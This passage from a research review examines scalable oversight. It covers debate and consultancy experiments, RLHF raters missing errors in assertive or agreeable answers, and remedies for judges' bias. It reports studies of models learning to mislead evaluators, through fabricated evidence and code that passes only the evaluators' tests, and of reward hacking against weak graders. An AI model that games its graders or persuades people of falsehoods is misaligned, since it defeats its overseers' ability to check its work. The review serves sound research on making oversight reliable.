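People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them evaluate an answer. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers as correct and were right 56% of the time. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and were right 67% of the time. People may have found a trace unhelpful because the answer already seemed wrong, so these figures don't show that a confusing explanation improves judgement. But they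 suggest that developers should not choose explanations by asking people which ones they find helpful.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems have turned these two arrangements into formal procedures. In consultancy, one advocate argues for an answer while a judge asks questions. Experimenters usually assign the advocate the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

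*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, acted as advocates and judges. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. Advocates could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard from only one advocate. The debates were also about a third shorter.

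The advocate had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the judges' errors in consultancies, while the honest advocate had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of their errors in debates. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilful advocates to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. They found no difference between the procedures when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

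Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the prediction about skill with language models as advocates, using questions about the same kind of stories. They made the advocates more persuasive by, for example, generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. LLM judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. As predicted, more persuasive advocates made LLM judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Accuracy rose in debates because being more persuasive helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

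These judges could not read the story, so part of the benefit may have come from receiving more of the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks with and without a hidden text, using only LLM judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On the hidden-text tasks, most judges also did better after a debate than on their own, but they did best when they were given the text. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and science questions, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than without one.

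Beating consultancy is also a low standard if the advocate has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believed such an advocate would be right 50% of the time, while one that always believed a model defending its own answer would be right as often as the model was. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the advocate defended the answer it would have chosen. Without an opponent, judges were about as likely to believe the advocate when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. On tasks without a hidden text, adding an opponent left the strongest judge's overall accuracy about the same and lowered the weaker judges' accuracy. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with people.

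### People who know that the model is usually right

A person reviewing an AI's answers usually expects most of them to be correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's own answer was right for three of them. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, a method related to asking people to consider the opposite.

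People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly more often than those who didn't (69%). Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time. People who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They were not clearly less accurate on the questions it got right, whereas the LLM judges in the 2024 experiments were. But the researchers had not planned this comparison. The model also sometimes argued for the right answer during the conversation, which helped some of the people who rejected its wrong answer.

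In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Domain experts had confirmed that, for each wrong answer, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

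Researching the questions online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. We would expect this if people who search with a claim already in mind check only whether the evidence is consistent with it. But questions hard enough to mislead GPT-4 may also have misleading or confusing pages about them online. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed people to research the same questions after seeing the opposite answer.

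### Debate with recent models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. No text was hidden from the judges. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When they instead read a consultancy, in which an advocate defended only one of the statements, with separate runs for each, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

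The evidence that debate was better than consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest. Final accuracy differed by 9 points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give a margin of error of about 15 points on that difference. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its improvement could reflect an unlucky start. But another group rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, before its members discussed it. That rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, though it does make a benefit to people more plausible.

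LLM judges gave much less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Three other proprietary models changed little or not significantly. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

Carro and colleagues also told LLM judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. For example, a judge might have to believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed and then assess a narrower claim about American policy on them. Reading a debate, which presented both sides, lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief from 16.7% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief also became less accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The declines may reflect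 biased assimilation, or the judges may simply have obeyed the prompt, which told them what to believe.

### Whether the judge checks the other side

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of why debate helps some LLM judges and not others. A stronger model wrote and defended a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and argued that it was right or wrong. The models chose which answers to defend, so the version without a critic was a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy, in which a model may have to defend an answer it was assigned.

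Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. The share of wrong solutions these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they didn't reject many more correct ones. For instance, the critic could point to an input that made a program fail, and the judge could work through that input itself. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs.

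In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was alone. The judges also checked what the critic said, and in the debates that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, they worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead, much as the Claude judges deferred to an expert's note.

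Hearing the other side therefore seems to have made gpt-oss-20B defer instead of checking whether the claim was true. But there were only five pairs, and the two that failed had both a weak critic and a judge that checked less, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. It does suggest that long debates are unnecessary for this kind of task, because a single critique produced almost all of the improvement and letting the two sides reply to each other added practically nothing.

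*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that weaker judges were more accurate when two models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when the models debated. Stronger judges could benefit more from debate. In one test, though, judges did best when they read two answers, with reasons, from models that had not interacted.

### Why the truth should win

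A judge with no other information can only pick the side that seems stronger. If the case for a falsehood seems stronger half the time, hearing both sides gives the right answer half the time. Debate therefore needs the condition Michael and colleagues describe, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This condition holds for a false claim about a log if the opponent can quote the line that contradicts it. It may not hold for a false claim about a long proof if the opponent needs pages to explain the error and the judge can't follow them.

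Experiments with language models give some evidence that true answers are easier to defend. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2024) both found that advocates were more persuasive when assigned the right answer, but in Kenton's study this advantage did not grow consistently as the advocates became more persuasive. The advantage may also come partly from training, because developers train models to be honest, which could make them bad at lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were better at persuading an LLM judge when they argued for what they believed. If that explains the advantage, debate favours whichever side the model believes and would offer little protection when that belief is wrong.

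A judge may also face advocates that have learned to persuade it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker LLM judge as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. When the judge saw only the model's own solution, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. When the judge also saw arguments from a critic trained to persuade it that the solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

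The model's accuracy also peaked slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it, and fell much less afterwards. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers. But this worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned that the judge favoured long arguments, wrote longer and longer ones, and soon won on almost every problem. The limit also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

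## What human feedback rewards when raters cannot check the answer

In RLHF, developers usually train a second model (the reward model or preference model) to predict raters' verdicts, and they train the main model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve false answers that sound right, the training rewards such answers, whatever the raters' reasons. How often this happens depends partly on what raters can check and what they are instructed to do.

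### What raters see and how long they have

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. In one instruction guide, accuracy is one of several qualities an answer should have, along with helpfulness, an understanding of the user's intent, and a clear and "appropriately warm" style. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so OpenAI does not simply reward agreement.

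Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost this kind of work because they had used AI to do it. The rules forbid ChatGPT, Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The ban keeps the ratings human but removes one quick way for raters to look into an unfamiliar claim.

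In its guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, Google told raters to rely on what they knew or on a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes, and some answers concerned high-stakes subjects. At least some Gemini raters later had to check facts, but one told the Guardian that her limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, according to the passage quoted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google also told Gemini raters not to skip prompts outside their expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and leave a note, according to Engadget's *Google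 accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

These accounts come from leaks and unhappy workers and cover a few projects in a large workforce. Google's contractors may employ as many as 12,000 AI workers, according to one estimate in The Nation (2025).

On other projects, paid workers write down what a good answer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, and each task took hours. On her next, she rated chatbot conversations on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. A rater who scores only tone can give a false answer full marks without making a mistake in the assigned task.

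### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowdworkers notice errors when their task is to find them. The study's AI models are long out of date, but there is less reason to think that human raters have changed. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be as users. Another group marked specific kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair.

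To vary assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction. It told them to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Another pair of instructions asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for an expert's technical language. These instructions could also change how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

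| Instruction to the model | Factual error: raters | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: raters | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

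In cautious answers, raters reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did. That fell to 21% in ordinary answers and 9% in assertive ones. The complexity of the answers made little difference to how many factual errors raters reported.

The researchers' figures are rough. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 to 60 answers per instruction, which would mean six factual errors among the cautious answers and 14 among the assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters saw far more answers, so the conclusion that an assertive tone made them report fewer errors is safer than any estimate of how many more they missed.

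Errors about the request are more revealing, because raters can catch them without outside knowledge. If a summary changes a figure in the article, for example, a rater can find the error by comparing two texts on the same page. Yet raters reported such errors in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The raters seem to have done less than check for consistency, since a careful consistency check would have caught these errors. They may have relied on the tone of an answer instead.

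Other results suggest that raters' general impression of an answer affected their specific judgements of it. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer under the wrong question, raters reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question.

The group that gave overall scores penalised refusals most heavily and gave much less weight to factual errors. Their scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), though better answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison known to have had standard RLHF, was more assertive than others with similar scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

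### Answers that match what the user believes

A false answer can also appeal to raters by agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

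Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that agreed with it. A preference model had scored the agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

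None of these crowdworkers had stated the misconception themselves, so they had no obvious reason to enjoy the agreement. Those who chose the false answer had probably found it convincing. Something similar may apply to the preference model used to train Claude 2. It preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time, but much of that may reflect the bare correction's lack of detail rather than a preference for flattery. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, and even on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer only 45% of the time.

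Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment samples people in five countries to study differences in values. An LLM judge labelled each claim a user had made, for example as valid, contested or invalid, and scored how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

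| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
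| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for answers that rightly agreed with a claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery.

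The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was largest for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Its voters were often judging answers to their own messages, so they may have liked being told they were right. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had no such motive. But the three collections differ in their questions, models and instructions, and the comparisons do not control for other qualities of the answers, so a more agreeable answer may have won because it was also clearer.

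### Training a model to win approval

A weakness in raters matters more if training teaches a model to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes, with the passage available, to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so evaluators could search the passage but not read it all. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own.

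The evaluators were better prepared than many raters. After a trial, Wen and colleagues kept 35 of the 45 freelancers they had hired for the reading task and 10 of the 20 students they had hired for the programming task. They dropped people who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or tested carelessly, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a small model against two reward models in separate runs. A task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts to do the same for programming. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing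 which were which:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After training, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the outputs became barely more correct. Once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

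The raters worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The change was in the model's outputs. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, but after training, arguments stayed consistent and supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence.

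Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the earlier version had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. These evaluators ran the code, so they did more than read for plausibility, but their approval had become weaker evidence that a program was correct. If they approved 80% of correct programs both before and after training, the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 2.7 (0.80 ÷ 0.296) to 1.7 (0.80 ÷ 0.479), where the denominators are the shares of wrong programs they approved.

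That result follows partly from the design, because the reward closely copied the evaluators' own method. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, such as a program passing all its tests. The false-positive rate rose much less with that reward, which suggests the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### The passage that the reward model never saw

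In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and reran part of it. They accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and say that training on users' feedback has already done so in deployed systems. They object that we can learn little about ordinary RLHF from this experiment, because it had bugs that would push almost any model towards persuasion.

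In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could assess only whether the argument sounded right, not whether the answer was correct. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare these shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86–89% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly become more accurate with so little information, so it could increase its reward only by arguing better.

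The programming task had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

They corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. They first repeated the original training and again saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, which is no better than guessing.

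In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages for the model and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage was essential for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern, although they say at one point that it does. Changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove the pattern, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

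Chandna and colleagues showed that the corrected model became more accurate, but they did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether people would find its remaining wrong answers easier or harder to catch.

The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, though the paper never discusses the omission. This is a fair defence of using a weak reward model, but a poor one of shortening the passage for the model being trained, since a developer would normally want that model to see the document it has to answer questions about. The team responded that such shortening is common in training software.

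The human measurements remain valid despite this criticism. People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the passage or could run the program. In the reading task, arguments that earned high scores from a reward model without the passage also persuaded people who had it. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that standard RLHF has this effect, and its percentages should not be used to estimate how large the effect would be. The programming result is stronger evidence, but it concerns a model trained on two easy tests. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' mathematics experiment gives separate evidence that a model can learn to exploit a grader that sees the whole problem.

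A grader without the passage can check only whether an argument is plausible and consistent. To measure how much harm this does, a researcher would have to give the full passage to the model being trained but not to the grader. In the runs Chandna and colleagues describe, the model and the grader either both had the full passage or both lacked it.

### Why a rater approves a falsehood

A rater who approves a false answer may have checked only whether it was consistent with the evidence, lacked the time or knowledge to do more, or been rating something other than truth. As with LLM judges, researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the conditions under which raters judge them.

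If raters are judging something other than truth, raters asked which of two answers is more accurate should choose differently from raters asked which they prefer. Hosking and colleagues used a similar design and found that raters gave little weight to factual errors in their overall scores. When raters had first gone through the list of errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. So a vote for an answer on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that the voter believed it. But the explanation that raters are judging something other than truth does not cover the crowdworkers whose task was to find factual errors, or Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who earned more for being right.

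If raters approve falsehoods because they lack time or knowledge, they should approve fewer when they get more time or the missing fact. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, but more time does not always help. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers did no better than someone who accepted every answer.

Raters may also be putting in too little effort, and an experimenter can test this by changing their pay. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, apparently to save work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Checking labels is simpler than checking an essay or a program, so this only weakly suggests that better pay would not be enough.

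Checking only for consistency is the hardest explanation to establish because it requires ruling out the others. An experimenter would need to tell raters to judge truth, give them plenty of time, and give them access to both supporting evidence that would appear whether or not the answer was true and evidence that would settle the question. The experimenter would then record whether raters stopped at the supporting evidence or went on to the decisive evidence.

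Wen and colleagues' programming task has most of these features, since evaluators could run any test they liked and the researchers recorded the tests. Many tests were too easy to expose the trained model's mistakes. But evaluators had only ten minutes for a difficult problem, so they may have written easy tests because they lacked time or skill, rather than because they were satisfied with consistency. Giving some evaluators an hour would help to distinguish these explanations. Those who had been short of time should start trying large or awkward inputs, while those satisfied with consistency should still approve the program after two or three easy tests.

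## Attempts to make judges check truth

Most remedies for judges' errors try to weaken the influence of the claim, or of notes that come with it. This can make a judge more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If a judge accepts 96% of correct items and rejects 25% of incorrect ones, and a warning changes those rates to 81% and 40%, the judge catches more errors but also rejects more correct items. The two rates still add up to 121%. Rates of 90% and 50% would be an improvement, because they add up to 140%.

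### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgement all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, trying to be fair should not help much, because people can sincerely try and still not think of the alternative. They tested this in two experiments with 150 people, one on how people evaluate new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, or were given materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Others were only asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair did.

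Reducing bias does not always improve judgement, though. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the technique might work. People may choose a point between the two possibilities, or thinking of an alternative may make them less certain and move them towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a judge gives a true claim a 90% chance of being true and a false claim 70%. Moving both halfway to 50% gives 70% and 60%. The judge is less overconfident about the false claim but still rates both claims as probably true.

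Later results are mixed. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75, but did not significantly change ratings of its service. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people rated the guilt of an innocent suspect. The researchers encouraged some of them to try to falsify their beliefs, some to concentrate on the evidence rather than the suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate. Because the suspect was innocent, even a general reluctance to believe in guilt would have made the ratings look more accurate. The paper suggests that these brief instructions may be too weak to change an established habit.

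Paying people to be accurate may not help either. *Reducing the causal illusion* found that financial incentives did not make people less likely to see a causal link that wasn't there, such as one between a treatment and recovery. People who give the treatment at almost every opportunity rarely see what happens without it, so they have little to compare against, however much they want to be right.

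Telling the judge what to look for might work better. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models in their number game such a prompt, based on a method for training people. They instructed each model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. After 2-4-6, for example, a model might pick the property "rising" and propose 6-4-2.

The paper's main result is that the opposites prompt and the one with the DAX and MED labels raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups where the model reasoned at length before answering. This average excludes the five set-ups without such reasoning, where the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25% and the DAX and MED prompt lowered it to 13%. With the opposites prompt, four of the five reasoning models for which the paper gives output lengths wrote 12–58% more text per turn, and the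 fifth, QwQ-32B, wrote 17% less.

A model had to state the right rule to succeed, so greater suspicion alone can't explain these gains. The gains also did not always come from models trying more often to disprove their hypotheses. With the opposites prompt, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, but its ratio of tests that contradicted its hypothesis to tests that fit it barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

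Jhaveri and colleagues then recorded the tests that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B proposed with the opposites prompt, and trained each model to propose similar tests without it. This raised success to about the same level as the prompt had. The training also helped in a different puzzle, in which a model has to work out which objects switch on a machine, but less than the prompt did there.

The trained models also attempted competition mathematics, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. The smaller one eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% before training, while the larger one's gains could be due to chance. But the experimenters told the model each time its answer was wrong, and a judge's main difficulty is finding out whether an answer is wrong. The result is therefore evidence that training helps a model correct errors it has been told about, not that it helps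 the model detect them.

### Evidence before context

Forensic scientists often rely more on controlling what an examiner knows at each stage than on instructions. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some laboratories withhold information irrelevant to the task, so that a fingerprint examiner sees only the prints. This can't fully solve the problem, because relevant information can also mislead. An examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print, and may then start finding its features in a smudged print from the crime scene.

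Linear sequential unmasking requires the examiner to study the crime-scene evidence before seeing anything about the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of an official inquiry's findings about circular reasoning in the Madrid fingerprint error. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that an expanded version, for other kinds of expert, starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist would examine the body before reading about the case.

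An LLM judge could likewise record its verdict before being shown an expert's note. It might still change its verdict to match the note, but the developer could see how much effect the note had. The claim itself is harder to withhold, since the judge needs it to reach a verdict. But in the migration case, the developer could ask the judge to describe the new database before revealing that the agent had reported success.

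Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how source labels affect the judgments of five small open-weight models. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older summarising software. The experimenters hid the labels, showed them as they were, reversed them, or replaced them with an official-looking badge that carried no information. In another condition, they showed reversed labels and revealed the true ones after the judge had decided. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model with the same content, so a sound judge should have called a tie regardless of the labels.

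They also compared three prompts. One asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before it could state any preference. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without adding or changing anything. The ranges below cover the five judges:

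| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pairs called ties | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with extra words | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a summary in a more confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

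Thinking about criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding and a confident tone, perhaps because a longer summary looks more complete. The improvement seems to have come from locking the notes. However, the judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so the experiment tested the effect of committing to evidence early rather than of withholding context, as sequential unmasking does.

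A judge that called every pair a tie would have got the best possible result in all four rows of the table. Frequent ties can't fully explain why the locked-notes judges' verdicts were stable, because the criteria-first judges also called most unlabelled pairs ties and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal. But the experiment can't show whether locked notes help a judge recognise a summary that really is better. To test this, Tapwal and colleagues would have needed pairs of clearly unequal quality and an independent record of which summary in each pair was better. They also did not measure the cost of the extra steps.

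### Answering before judging

AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models mark weaker models' answers across 21 tasks. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when marking wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

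Lin and colleagues had each judge answer the question before seeing anyone else's answer, then gave the judge its own answer as the reference. This is still a consistency check, but the answer under review did not influence the reference. The judge has to produce one extra answer per question, which the developer can reuse for every model under test. For long agent tasks, such as a database migration, the judge would have to do the whole job itself.

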